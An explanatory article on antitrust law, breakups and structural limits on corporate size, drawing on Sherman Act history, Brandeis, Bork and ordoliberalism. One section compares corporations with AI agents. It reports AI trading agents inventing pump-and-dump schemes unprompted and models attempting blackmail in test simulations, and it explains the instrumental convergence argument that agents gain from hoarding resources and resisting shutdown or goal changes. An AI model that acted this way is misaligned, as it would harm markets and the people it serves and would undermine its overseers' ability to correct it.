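# Antitrust breakups and structural limits on the size and power of corporations and AI agents

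## What is an artificial person, and how can the law limit its power?

An artificial person is an entity other than a human being that can legally own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. The most familiar kind is the business corporation. A corporation can outlive its founders, pool the money of many thousands of investors and buy other corporations, and some have become so powerful that governments have tried to limit their power. The best-known limit is antitrust law, which most other countries call competition law. It forbids certain agreements between firms, certain ways of winning or keeping a monopoly, and certain mergers. Courts have used it to order firms to sell or spin off parts of their business, which is called a divestiture or, if it is large, a breakup. Other statutes have capped the size of companies, required particular kinds of business to be separately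 owned, or allowed a monopoly but regulated its prices.

Many of these rules are structural limits, which govern what a firm may own or how large it may be rather than how it must behave. Legal scholars have disagreed for more than a century about whether such limits should target private power itself or only harm to consumers. Some have recently begun to ask how the law should treat AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue goals over many steps and act on their own, for instance by running software, spending money or directing other AI systems.

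### The corporation in law

The standard American definition of a corporation dates from 1819, when Chief Justice John Marshall described it in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law." A corporation has only the properties that its charter, the founding document, confers on it. Marshall counted "immortality" and "individuality" among the most important, since they allow the law to treat a changing succession of people as one and the same. The Court decided a narrower question, holding that New Hampshire legislation violated the Constitution's Contract Clause. *What Was the Dartmouth College Case Really About* (2021), an article in the Vanderbilt Law Review, notes that later scholars have fixed on two sentences of the opinion and found "talismanic meaning" in them. Marshall's definition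 describes the legal form well but settles rather little about how much power a corporation should have.

Modern statutes set out a corporation's properties in detail. Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many of the largest American companies, gives every corporation perpetual succession unless its certificate of incorporation sets a term. The corporation may sue, borrow, appoint agents, make contracts, and hold or sell any kind of property anywhere. It may also set up other corporations and buy and vote their shares, so one company can control a long chain of others. A company whose main business is owning such controlling stakes is a holding company. The law prohibits a few activities (an ordinary Delaware corporation may not take deposits or issue notes that circulate as money), but its list of powers does not limit a corporation's size.

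Early corporate charters often capped a company's capital and limited its purpose. The general incorporation laws that followed kept these limits at first, but states dropped most of them as they competed for the business of chartering companies. Justice Louis Brandeis told this history in his partial dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Liggett v. Lee* (1933). Even where a charter still restricts a company's purposes, the restriction is weak. Under the Delaware Code, an act beyond a corporation's powers remains valid, and only the corporation's stockholders, the state's Attorney General, or the corporation itself in a suit against its own officers or directors can object that it exceeded those powers.

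Brandeis thought the states had given away more than they needed to. He considered doing business in corporate form a privilege that a state could grant to companies with a small capital and refuse to companies with a large one. The majority in *Liggett* disagreed and struck down the part of a Florida chain-store tax that charged companies more if they had stores in more than one county.

### The three core antitrust provisions

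With the caps mostly gone, federal antitrust law became the main legal restraint on corporate power in the United States. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, follows the legal scholars Daniel Francis and Christopher Sprigman in describing three pillars of this law, two of which come from the *Sherman Act* of 1890.

Section 1 of that act outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would ban an ordinary partnership, since two partners agree not to compete with each other. The Supreme Court therefore decided long ago that it covers only unreasonable restraints, as the FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies) explains in its guide to the law. Some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids, are illegal "per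 se", so the court will hear no justification. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm.

Section 1 applies only to agreements, which matters for the AI pauses Felstead discusses. It does not apply if one AI laboratory decides alone to pause the development of a dangerous model, but rival laboratories that sign a contract to pause together risk per se condemnation because they have agreed to restrict output. Section 1 also generally does not cover firms that merely watch one another and act alike without an agreement.

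Section 2 makes it a crime for a single firm or a group to monopolize any part of trade, or to attempt or conspire to do so. Holding a monopoly is lawful if the firm won it by making a better or cheaper product. An FTC fact sheet defines monopolization as market power plus "exclusionary or predatory acts without business justification". Its examples are pricing below cost, tying the sale of two products together and refusing to deal.

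The third main provision is Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids anyone to acquire the stock or assets of another business if the result "may be substantially to lessen competition" or to move the market towards monopoly. Because of the word "may", the government can challenge an acquisition that will probably harm competition without waiting for the harm to occur. Since 1976, the parties to a large merger have also had to notify the government and observe a waiting period before closing. According to *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law*, a Texas Law Review article, federal enforcers have in recent years brought more cases under Section 7 than under any other antitrust provision.

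None of the three provisions limits the size of a firm that grows only by building more factories and selling good products at low prices. Such a firm could go from a tenth of its market to nine-tenths without making an agreement with a rival, committing an exclusionary act or buying another company.

The Sherman Act sets fines of up to $100 million for a corporation and $1 million for an individual, who can also go to prison for up to ten years. The Act does not mention breakups, but courts have found the power to order them in Section 4, which authorizes courts to "prevent and restrain" violations. The Department of Justice, the FTC and state attorneys general bring civil cases. Private parties can also sue, for three times the damage they suffered.

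### Market share and market power

Sections 2 and 7 both require a court to decide how much power a firm has. Courts usually start by defining a market, the set of products and sellers among which buyers could reasonably switch. A firm's market share is its portion of the sales in that market, while its market power is its ability to keep prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing too many customers.

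Suppose a thousand people cross a river by ferry each day, 900 of them with one company, Northline, and another 2,000 cross by bus over a bridge. Northline's share is 90% if the market is ferries, but 30% if it is all river crossings. The Department of Justice's *Section 2 Report*, published in 2008 and withdrawn the next year, treats the difference between ordinary market power and the monopoly power that Section 2 requires as largely a matter of degree. In the 1945 *Alcoa* case, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a 90% share is enough for a monopoly, 60 or 64% is doubtful, and 33% is certainly not enough. Courts have often started from these rough thresholds, which the Department of Justice quotes. By these thresholds, Northline is clearly a monopolist if the market is ferries and clearly not one if the market is all river crossings.

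In *Market Power and Market Definition in Monopolization Cases*, the economist Lawrence White writes that plaintiffs usually argue for a narrow market and defendants for a broad one, and he complains that such cases lack a sound method for choosing between them.

One way to look beyond market share is to ask whether Northline could profitably raise its fare. Suppose competition had held the fare at $5, and each passenger costs the company $2 to carry. It earns $3 on each of 900 passengers, or $2,700 a day towards its boats and its profit. At a fare of $6 it earns $4 per passenger, so it needs only 675 passengers to earn the same amount. If 100 people switch to the bus, the company earns $3,200, so the increase is profitable and Northline has market power. If 400 switch, it earns only $2,000 and has to reverse the increase. A rival who could put a second boat on the river within a month would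 also make the increase unprofitable, however high Northline's share had been. A high share is therefore evidence of market power, but it can be weak evidence.

### Kinds of limit

Antitrust suits are only one source of limits. The six kinds of limits below differ in what they restrict and in whether they apply before or after a firm gains power.

| Kind of limit | What it restricts | Before or after power is gained | Example |
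|---|---|---|---|
| Breakup | Which businesses or assets one firm may keep | After | The division of Standard Oil in 1911 |
| Structural separation | Which kinds of business may share an owner | Usually before; sometimes firms must sell what they already own | The Banking Act of 1933, which split commercial from investment banking |
| Numerical cap | Size itself, in capital, share or number of outlets | Before | New York's $2 million ceiling on a business corporation's capital, in force until 1881 |
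| Merger control | Growth by buying other firms | Before | Section 7 of the Clayton Act |
| Regulated monopoly | Prices, profits and terms of service | After, or from the day the state grants the monopoly | The Bell telephone system before its breakup in 1984 |
| Conduct remedy | Particular behaviour of a firm that stays whole | After | The 2002 order that made Microsoft disclose technical interfaces to other software makers |

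Only the numerical cap addresses size directly; the New York example comes from Brandeis's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court. A cap is also the easiest limit to apply, because an official can read a company's capital from a filing, while a merger case depends on a forecast and a breakup depends on a long trial about the past. But a cap stops a firm that grew by being good at its work as well as one that bought its rivals.

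Regulated monopoly and conduct remedies leave the firm's structure alone, so someone has to keep monitoring the firm. In the United States, specialised commissions have mostly done this. White (2013) notes in *Monopoly and Dominant Firms* that antitrust could in principle have turned judges into price regulators, but that American policy has mostly not done so.

### Why scholars compare corporations with AI agents

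The comparison rests on two similarities, and the first is about control. Brandeis wrote in 1933 that shareholders owned the big corporations but a few managers controlled them, and that this separation had removed many of the old checks on the misuse of wealth. He called such corporations a "Frankenstein monster" that the states had created through their incorporation laws.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a similar gap between AI agents and the people who make and use them. According to the paper, an agent generalizes its goals from its training data, its training rewards, the instructions of its developer and user, and whatever else it encounters. No human fully controls or observes that mixture. The paper cites AI trading agents that devised pump-and-dump schemes (driving up a price in order to sell at the top) without being asked, and simulations in which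 leading models attempted blackmail. Researchers designed those simulations to put the models' goals in conflict, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but provide little evidence of how common it is.

The legal scholar Jack Balkin disagrees with this picture because the law does not treat AI agents as having rights or duties. He has argued that the key question for law is how to divide these among the humans involved. Arbel and colleagues reply on practical grounds that the law holds employees liable as well as employers because an employer cannot foresee or prevent everything an employee does. They think the same will be true of AI agents, whether or not the agents are conscious. They propose the A-corp, a legal entity that humans would own and AI systems would run. It would hold the systems' property and answer for them in court. Creating it would require new law, since Delaware,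 for example, requires a corporation's directors to be natural persons. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, has instead argued for a ban on algorithms running businesses, because she thinks such entities would be useful mostly for crime.

The second similarity is the incentive to gather resources. The computer scientists Steve Omohundro and Stuart Russell and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have each developed the instrumental convergence argument, which starts from the observation that some things help with almost any goal. An agent trying to cure a disease and an agent trying to win at chess will both do better with more money, energy and computing power. Both will also do better if nobody switches them off or changes their goals first. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A capable agent that plans ahead therefore has a reason to gather resources and protect itself,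 even if its makers never gave it either aim. Much the same is true of a corporation, since its charter may name any lawful purpose and money helps with nearly all of them.

This argument concerns what would be useful to an agent and does not show that every agent will hoard resources. An agent with a small, hour-long task needs very little. Extra resources are worth less as they accumulate, and taking them can provoke a response. Arbel and colleagues build on that last point, arguing that if agents need property to pursue their goals, a court that can take it away has leverage over them. That leverage depends on the court being able to find the agent's assets and on the agent being limited in what it can do without them.

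The comparison has limits of its own, and four differences bear on whether rules written for companies could work on AI agents.

- **Speed.** A large merger takes months to negotiate and then waits for the government. An AI agent can take on helpers, use them and dismiss them within a single task.
- **Copying.** A corporation can multiply by forming subsidiaries, but each one needs a filing and someone to run it. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents, and Arbel and colleagues reckon that starting another instance of a model is millions of times easier than manufacturing a corporate identity.
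- **Merging.** Section 7 looks for a purchase of stock or assets. Two agents that pool their memories or adopt the same goal may have bought nothing from each other.
- **No fixed body or registry entry.** A company is as intangible as Marshall said, yet its name is on a public register. A single conversation with an AI model can jump between chips in different parts of the world, and it is often unclear which collection of models and copies should count as one agent.

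Under Marshall's definition, a corporation exists only in law, so a state can end one by dissolving it. An AI agent, however, is software that keeps running whether or not the law recognises it. The Sherman Act applies to "persons", which it defines to include corporations and associations existing under the law of some state or country. An agent with no such legal form is probably neither, so a court that wanted to restrain it would first have to find the person or company behind it.

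## Were the antitrust laws meant to limit power or to protect consumers?

The Sherman Act of 1890 banned restraints of trade and monopolization without explaining what was wrong with them, so judges have had to supply the reason. Their choice affects how the law treats a firm that grows to 90 percent of its market by selling good products at low prices. Under the consumer welfare standard, courts judge conduct by its effects on buyers (through price, output, quality and innovation) and would have no objection to this firm. The Brandeisian view, named after Justice Louis Brandeis, is that antitrust should also limit concentrated private power as such, and this firm may have more of it than any cartel. Supporters of both views have claimed that the Congress of 1890 agreed with them.

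### Rival readings of the Sherman Act

The modern argument began with Robert Bork, then a law professor at Yale. In *Legislative Intent and the Policy of the Sherman Act* (1966), he concluded from the congressional debates that judges should weigh only "that value we would today call consumer welfare." Judges were to distinguish agreements that made the economy more efficient from those that restricted output.

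Bork drew his evidence partly from Senator John Sherman's drafts, which outlawed combinations that tended "to advance the cost to the consumer". He also cited the rules that Congress expected courts to apply. Courts were to ban cartels even if they kept struggling small firms in business, and to allow monopolies won purely by superior skill, even though these would ruin small rivals as surely as monopolies won unfairly. Bork admitted that legislators worried about farmers and small businessmen, but he thought they wanted courts to help these groups only when that also helped consumers.

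Bork used "consumer welfare" in an odd sense. The economist Grandy (1993) explains in *Original Intent and the Sherman Antitrust Act* that Bork would allow a merger that gave a firm market power if the cost savings exceeded the "deadweight loss", which is the value to buyers of the goods no longer sold, minus the cost of making them. Suppose two firms together sell 1,000 widgets at $1.00 each, which is also what a widget costs to make. They merge, cut their cost to 95 cents, raise the price to $1.10 and sell 900. Customers pay $90 more for the 900 widgets. The people who would have bought the other 100 go without something they valued slightly above its cost, a loss of about $5. The firm saves $45. The merger passes Bork's test because $45 is more than $5. The $90 doesn't count, since the firm gains what its customers lose.

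The law professor Robert Lande thought the $90 overcharge mattered most. Lande (1982), in *Wealth Transfers as the Original and Primary Concern of Antitrust*, argued that Congress chiefly wanted to stop firms from gaining the power to overcharge, so the widget merger should fail. Lande (1999), in *Proving the Obvious*, recalls that in 1978 his boss at the FTC, Jack Kirkwood, asked him to read the legislative histories and decide between two views of antitrust. One was the older social and political view. The other was the newer view of the Chicago School, a group of scholars, including Bork, who wanted efficiency to be the only goal. Lande decided that both were wrong. He argued that legislators in 1890 did not even know that monopoly pricing wastes resources, so they could hardly have passed a law to prevent the waste. He also objected to Bork's use of the term "consumer welfare" for a standard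 that ignores a $90 overcharge to consumers, since most economists would call the sum of producers' and consumers' gains "total welfare".

Other scholars focus on sellers. Grandy thinks Congress, if anything, cared more about producers and fair competition between them. Kirkwood's *Antitrust's Fairness Goal* extends Lande's thesis to cover suppliers whom trusts underpaid as well as customers they overcharged. Others, including Judge Learned Hand, find in the debates a political aim of protecting citizens from great concentrations of wealth.

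The most cynical reading is that the Act was a product of special interests. DBx (2022), a blogger at Cafe Hayek, quotes a 1990 article by Robert Bradley which says the law rewarded "less-efficient business rivals" of the trusts. In this account, the law also diverted attention from the tariff, which kept out foreign competition and was raised by Congress later in 1890. An article from the Independent Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that the trusts were expanding their output and cutting prices faster than smaller domestic firms, which is not what one expects of a monopoly.

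### What Sherman and his colleagues said

Sherman gave his main speech on March 21, 1890, and the text in the Congressional Record has passages that support each side. Much of it is about prices. He said a trust could raise or lower them at will, and that the selfishness of its owners "compels it to disregard the interest of the consumer." He answered the defence that combinations made goods more cheaply by saying that "this saving of cost goes to the pockets of the producer." That remark fits Lande's reading well but is hard to reconcile with Bork's analysis, which counts a saving in full no matter who keeps it.

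Bork partly answers the charge that nobody in 1890 understood the waste caused by monopoly pricing. He quotes Sherman as saying that combinations increase prices and "thereby diminish the amount of commerce", so Sherman saw that high prices reduce sales. But that observation falls well short of supporting a rule that ignores overcharges.

Sherman also devoted a good deal of the speech to small producers. He defined "industrial liberty" as the right of every man to work and produce, and to ship his goods on equal terms. His example was George Rice, an Ohio oil refiner who competed with Standard Oil. Standard pressured a railroad into carrying Standard's oil for 10 cents a barrel, charging Rice 35 cents, and giving Standard the extra 25. Rice was losing because of this arrangement, and nothing in the story suggests that he was bad at refining oil. Sherman presented this as a wrong done to Rice,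 without first considering the effect on kerosene prices.

Sherman called corporations "the most useful agencies of modern civilization". He thought that a corporation, though "an artificial person without fear of death", could not monopolize anything if others could form rival companies on equal terms. But he thought the law had to treat a corporation differently from a human being. He argued that nobody could prove a corporation's intention, so courts should look at the tendency of its actions.

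Later judges quoted the political passages of Sherman's speech. Sherman said that a trust's powers, if held by a single man, would be "a kingly prerogative, inconsistent with our form of government". He argued that a people that would not endure a political king should not endure a king over the necessities of life. He called inequality of wealth and opportunity the most threatening of the problems then agitating the public, and told the Senate to heed the people's appeal "or be ready for the socialist, the communist, and the nihilist."

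Bork replies that the king is an analogy, and that Sherman immediately explained that this "autocrat of trade" would prevent competition and fix prices. He says that in the inequality passage Sherman was listing all the sins of the trusts, and that greater equality would at most be a welcome by-product of a decision reached on other grounds. Both replies are reasonable about what a court should do with the speech, but less convincing about why Sherman gave it.

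Sherman also read into the record a recent Michigan ruling against the Diamond Match Company, which had brought in or bought out 31 match manufacturers and closed all but about 13 of their factories. One judge doubted that free government could last long where corporations accumulated so much money. Another wrote that it was "no answer" that the company had reduced the price of matches. Taken alone, that line supports the Brandeisian view, but the judge's reason was that the company could raise the price again whenever it liked.

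Sherman's own remarks on tariffs lend some support to the special-interest reading. On March 21 he said that any tariff that aided a combination should be changed promptly. Three days later, Grandy reports, he dismissed tariff reduction as "quack medicine". But the debates are poor evidence for or against this reading, since a senator who voted for a bill to please a constituent with a failing refinery would not have said so on the floor. Falling prices also do not prove that the trusts were harmless, because buyers could still have been paying too much if costs fell faster than prices.

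### Why the debates cannot settle it

The bill that Sherman defended never became law. After a week of amendments, Senator Orville Platt of Connecticut said he was "entirely sick of this idea that the lower the prices are the better", and the Senate voted 31 to 28 to send the bill to its Judiciary Committee, on which Sherman did not sit. The committee struck out the clause about costs to the consumer and added the older legal phrase "restraint of trade". It also dropped an amendment by Senator Nelson Aldrich that would have exempted combinations which lowered the cost of production, and which Sherman had complained "practically fritters away the substantial elements of this bill." The new version passed the Senate by 52 votes to 1 and the House by 242 to 0.

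Grandy, who tells this history in detail, infers that Congress rejected a consumer-welfare standard. That goes a little too far, because the committee also deleted the clause about "full and free competition", and nobody infers that Congress rejected competition. The failure of Aldrich's amendment is harder for Bork to explain, because the amendment was close to his own test.

Senators came close to addressing this question directly when John Kenna asked whether the bill would make a criminal of a man who captured a whole trade by skill alone, such as a Kentucky dealer in shorthorn cattle. Senator George Edmunds, who chaired the committee, said no. Senator George Hoar explained that monopoly meant engrossing a trade "by means which prevent other men from engaging in fair competition". Bork reads this as concern for consumers, since the dealer's ruined rivals get no protection. Grandy points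 out that Edmunds and Hoar considered only what the dealer had done to other dealers and did not mention the buyers of cattle. I think Grandy better describes the test the senators applied, while Bork better describes its result. The exchange counts against the view that Congress objected to size itself, because the dealer would have had the entire trade.

Legislators had little reason to rank their goals. They thought the trust that crushed Rice would go on to overcharge everybody, so a law against it would help refiners, households and the republic alike. Bork treats their silence about any conflict between these goals as "compelling evidence" that consumers were to win whenever one arose, but it is equally consistent with nobody having considered the question. At least one legislator, Representative William Mason, did address such a conflict. He said that no reduction in price could justify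 driving honest men out of business, and by Grandy's account, Bork conceded that this did not fit his interpretation.

It is also hard to attribute a single intent to some three hundred legislators. Bork acknowledged this in a footnote, writing that he was trying "to construct the thing we call 'legislative intent'" and not to describe what each member thought. Sherman left the courts to draw the line between lawful and unlawful combinations case by case. The record best supports the reading that Congress worried about both overcharging and the exclusion of rivals, and least supports the reading that it cared only about efficiency. Judges have to look beyond the record for a rule to decide hard cases, and the question then becomes what antitrust ought to do.

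### Brandeis and Hand against bigness

Brandeis's fullest judicial statement against bigness is his 1933 dissent in *Liggett v. Lee*, a case about a chain-store tax rather than antitrust law. He wrote that corporations had begun as an efficient tool for private business but had grown so large that they could sometimes "dominate the State". By his figures, the 200 largest companies outside banking directly controlled about a quarter of the national wealth. He also worried about character and opportunity. He feared that where a few men direct the working lives of hundreds of thousands, most people never learn to run anything, and he thought a democracy needs citizens who have. These objections do not depend on prices, so they would apply equally to a chain store that sold groceries for less than the independent shops.

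Twelve years later Judge Hand put a similar view into antitrust law. The government had accused Alcoa of monopolizing aluminum ingot. Too few Supreme Court justices could take part, so the case went to the federal appeals court in New York, according to a later ruling in the same litigation, *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1950). The appeals court's decision in effect had the Supreme Court's authority. Hand wrote that Congress had acted partly in the belief that great industrial consolidations are "inherently undesirable, regardless of their economic results." He said the antitrust laws aimed to preserve an industry of small units "for its own sake and in spite of possible cost."

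With those last words, Hand conceded that buyers may have to pay for the policy, a result Bork would later attack. But Hand also wrote that the law must not turn against a successful competitor when he wins. Readers of the opinion have found it hard to say how Alcoa's steady expansion to meet demand differed from winning. The Supreme Court took up the preference for small firms in some of its later merger cases, including *Brown Shoe* in 1962.

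### Bork's standard reaches the courts

By the 1970s many judges and scholars thought that this case law had gone wrong. Bork's *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) argued that in the name of competition the courts were protecting inefficient competitors at consumers' expense. *The State Antitrust Paradox*, published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group that agrees with Bork, lists the book's main principles: consumer welfare should be the overriding goal, and efficiencies that raise output and lower prices are good even when they concentrate a market or hurt less efficient firms.

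The courts had begun to move toward Bork's view before his book appeared. In 1976 a federal appeals court in California refused to treat a manufacturer's limits on its dealers as automatically illegal, reasoning that the Sherman Act "had as its goal the promotion of consumer welfare". *An Introduction to Bork (1966)* describes this as an express adoption of his thesis. In 1979, in *Reiter v. Sonotone*, the Supreme Court cited Bork's book and wrote that Congress had designed the Act as a "consumer welfare prescription". Judge Douglas Ginsburg writes in *Bork’s "Legislative Intent" and the Courts* (2014) that this idea has been the foundation of antitrust policy ever since.

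The *Reiter* case is an odd basis for Bork's version of consumer welfare. The Court had to decide whether people who had paid too much for hearing aids could sue for damages. In the passage reprinted by The Sling, an antitrust website, it rejected the idea that Congress had meant to exclude people who buy at retail for personal use. Their injury was the overcharge, which cancels out in Bork's calculation. The Court used Bork's phrase, but Lande's theory explains the result better. By 1999 Lande could list many scholars, along with both federal agencies, who accepted that transfers from buyers should count. He was counting support for his own theory, but his list includes people usually placed in the Chicago School. In practice, "consumer welfare" now usually means that a merger must not harm buyers, however much it saves the firm.

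### The Brandeisian revival and its critics

Lina Khan reopened the older argument in 2017 with *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, an article she published as a law student. Amazon had kept prices low for years and earned little profit, while investors rewarded it for growing. Khan argued that regulators who looked mainly at prices would miss the dangers in the structure of its business. Amazon could afford to sell below cost for a long time, and it ran a marketplace that its rivals depended on, where it could study their sales. She proposed stricter rules against selling below cost and against combining businesses in this way, or failing that, regulating dominant platforms as utilities. Tim Wu, a professor at Columbia, followed in 2018 with *The Curse of Bigness*, a title borrowed from Brandeis. Wu stressed the political danger of concentrated industry and wanted courts to ask whether conduct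 harmed the process of competition, without having to calculate anyone's welfare. Khan later chaired the FTC, and Wu advised President Biden.

Critics of the revival complain first that its standards are vague. Bork had already made this point against Hand, who never said whether small units should always prevail over low prices or, if only sometimes, when. A company that reads such an opinion cannot tell what it may do. Brandeisians answer that their preferred rules are often clearer. A ban on mergers above a certain market share takes a page to write, whereas a trial about net effects on consumers takes years and a team of economists on each side. That is a good answer when they propose such a rule, but not when they propose an open-ended test in which a judge weighs price against democracy.

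The second complaint is that protecting small firms can raise the prices consumers pay. *The Invention of Antitrust* (2023) faults Brandeis for a "persistent failure to acknowledge the relationship between greater efficiency and larger size", which economists of his day clearly saw. Brandeis argued that many trusts had grown well past their most efficient size and survived by controlling their markets. This was true of only some trusts. Where larger firms are more efficient, somebody has to pay to keep small ones alive. That can hurt poorer households most, because they spend more of their income on the goods that big retailers sell cheaply. A Brandeisian can say that independence is worth the price, as people say of many public goods, but should then be willing to say how high that price is.

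An official who may act against a company for being too powerful can also pick one that has annoyed the president, and can always find some public value to cite. Supporters of the revival reply that private interests already exert political power in the present system through lobbying and hired experts. That may be so, but it is a reason to bind officials to fixed rules rather than give them a wide choice of goals.

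The consumer welfare standard has its own gaps, and the plainest is political power. Price studies don't show whether a firm can get a regulation rewritten. Defenders of the standard mostly accept this and point to other laws. Hovenkamp, in *Antitrust Policy And Inequality Of Wealth*, asks why anyone would redistribute wealth through antitrust when more explicit tools exist. The same argument applies to political power, which could be curbed more explicitly by limits on lobbying or campaign money. But a legislature would have to pass those laws, and the firms concerned can lobby it.

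The loss of rivals is a slower problem. If a dominant firm buys or starves every company that might have challenged it in ten years, today's prices may not change. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, thinks this fear is overblown. He notes that Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable in mobile phones until Apple and Android displaced them, and that digital platforms have generally cut prices and widened choice. His phone example is strong, but others are weaker. He cites Cisco's fall, but that was a fall in its share price. He also cites the drop in Facebook use among American teenagers, from 71% to 32%, as a sign of how quickly leaders lose their place, but the same survey found Instagram gaining, and one company owns both.

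### A merger on which the standards disagree

Workers are the hardest test, because a merger that is good for shoppers can be bad for them. Suppose a town has two chicken-processing plants and no other employer for people with those skills. The plants employ 1,000 people in total, each working 2,000 hours a year at $20 an hour. They merge, and a single modern production line saves $6 million a year, of which $4 million reaches shoppers across the country as lower prices. With no other firm competing for these workers, the merged firm then cuts the wage to $18, and 100 workers quit. Each year, the 900 who stay lose a total of $3.6 million, and those who leave lose about $200,000 if the next best use of their time is worth $19 an hour on average.

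| Standard | What it counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, as in Bork's arithmetic | The $6 million saving, less the $200,000 lost by those who quit | Allow |
| Prices to buyers | The $4 million price cut | Allow |
| Fairness to buyers and suppliers | The price cut and the workers' $3.8 million loss | Block, unless the shoppers' gain may offset the loss |
| Brandeisian | All of this, and the town's dependence on one employer | Block, even if the wage never falls |

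In the third row, shoppers gain $200,000 more than the workers lose, and the disagreement is about whether that gain can offset the loss. A judge who could weigh the two together would allow the merger, but American merger law generally does not allow this. The Supreme Court held in 1963, in *Philadelphia National Bank*, that benefits in one market cannot excuse a loss of competition in another, and the workers sell their labour in a different market from the one where shoppers buy chicken. Courts have also acted on harm to sellers. In 2022 a federal judge stopped Penguin Random House from buying Simon & Schuster because writers of expected bestsellers would have had fewer publishers bidding for their books.

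So current law could block the chicken merger without Brandeis's argument, provided that the government could prove the harm to wages. A defender of consumer welfare can accept this and say that buyer power is market power on the buying side. Kirkwood would add that the Congress of 1890 objected to both buyer and seller power, and Sherman did complain that a trust "commands the price of labor without fear of strikes". The Brandeisian adds the concern in the last row. If the firm promised in a binding contract to keep paying $20, the economic harm would be gone, but a foreman with a grudge could still end a person's working life in that town.

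### Enforcers and courts in 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration kept more of the revival than many people expected. In February 2025 the new FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told his staff in a memorandum that the merger guidelines issued under Khan in 2023 remained in effect. Under those guidelines, reduced competition for workers counts as a harm even if shoppers pay lower prices. Gail Slater, who took over the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in March, said in an April speech at Notre Dame that antitrust should protect individual liberty from corporate as well as government tyranny, a view similar to Sherman's. Barnett, who dislikes the whole trend, groups the enforcers under Biden and Trump together.

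Judges have been more cautious. Two have found that Google illegally maintained monopolies, one in search and the other in advertising technology, but both declined to break it up. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) calls this a refusal to take away the company's weapons. Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs on the government's side. The findings against Google matter more to the dispute over purpose than the remedies do. Neither judge held that Google broke the law by being large. Judge Leonie Brinkema objected that publishers used Google's advertising software because Google had "compelled" them to, not because they thought it was better. Senator Hoar made much the same distinction in 1890, when he explained why the cattle dealer from Kentucky had nothing to fear from the law.

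## Does concentrated private power threaten freedom even when prices are low?

Senator Hoar's cattle dealer broke no law by winning the whole shorthorn trade through skill, and his customers may have been well served. But a farmer who wanted a shorthorn bull could now buy only from him, and so had a reason to stay on good terms with him whatever he charged. Brandeis thought this kind of private power was dangerous in itself. Two other schools have made the case more systematically: the ordoliberals, a group of German economists and lawyers, and the republicans, political philosophers who take their idea of freedom from ancient Rome.

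### The ordoliberal argument

Ordoliberalism began in Freiburg, where the economist Walter Eucken and the lawyers Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth worked together during the Nazi period. German governments had encouraged cartels and most German economists had accepted them, but the Freiburg group did not. According to an essay in ProMarket, the group's archenemy was power "of all varieties and in all combinations", private as well as public.

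*The Competitive Order and Its Implementation* (Eucken 2006, translated from a 1949 essay) begins with the failure of laissez-faire. Nineteenth-century states guaranteed property and freedom of contract, then let people choose their own forms of business. But sellers avoid competing whenever they can. Eucken gives the example of three bakers in a medieval town, who have no reason to compete if they can agree not to. Cartels and combines used their freedom of contract to take that freedom from others. Workers came to depend on employers and dealers on cartels, and the standard terms these groups imposed displaced much of the state's contract law. The groups then gained influence over trade policy and used it to strengthen their positions.

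Low prices did not reassure Eucken, who noted that when a few large firms fight for a market, they often set prices well below cost to hurt an opponent and impose their will.

Eucken wanted the state to set the rules of the market and leave daily decisions to firms and households. He thought it should open markets by lifting import bans, weakening patents and prohibiting tactics such as predatory pricing. He wanted an independent monopoly office, subject only to the law, to dissolve avoidable monopolies and supervise unavoidable ones, such as a town's gas supplier, so that they behave as if they had competitors. He rejected nationalization because it merges economic and political power and gives the supervisor a stake in the monopoly's profits. He also did not trust workers' representatives to restrain a monopoly from within. Germany had tried that in its coal syndicate after 1919, and the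 miners often agreed to higher coal prices in exchange for higher wages.

Eucken expected unavoidable monopolies to be rare. His argument is much weaker where large firms are cheaper to run than small ones, because the office must then either break up efficient firms or supervise many powerful ones. He thought a state could not supervise that many, because the firms would have too much political influence.

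### From "pitiless de-concentration" to section 32f

Böhm at first called for "pitiless de-concentration of the private economy", a phrase Cole and Hartmann quote in *Ordoliberalism*. A 1949 draft law, named after the official Paul Josten, would have banned cartels and allowed the authorities to break up dominant firms.

Germany's competition act of 1957 was much milder. Cole and Hartmann read the minutes of the parliamentary committee that drafted it, whose most active member was Böhm. The minutes record three times that all members opposed a ban on dominant positions. Böhm said the law could not forbid a firm to grow to its most efficient size, even if it came to dominate part of a market. He worried more that such firms would shut out newcomers than that they would overcharge customers. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, said the law should prevent the abuse of market power without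 taking the power away. The draft provided for unbundling only where firms had merged without permission. The act as passed contained no power to block mergers, and Germany added one in 1973.

The minutes show what Böhm would accept in a bill that had to pass, and he may have wanted more. But the committee usually noted its members' disagreements, and the minutes attribute several of the points in favour of large firms to Böhm himself.

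Germany returned to something like the older idea in November 2023, when section 32f of the act came into force. If the federal competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, finds a significant and continuing malfunction of competition after completing an inquiry into a whole sector, it can order remedies, up to the forced sale of part of a company. Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2023* stresses that the authority can order these remedies even if nobody has broken competition law. A forced sale is a last resort, available only against dominant firms and a few companies that the authority has found to be of paramount importance across markets. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, the whole procedure takes no more than 36 months, half of them for the second stage.

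So a German company can now be made to give up a business for being too powerful, even if it hasn't abused its position. But the authority must still show harm to competition. A dominant firm in a market that rivals can easily enter should be safe, however many people depend on it.

### How a kind monopolist can dominate

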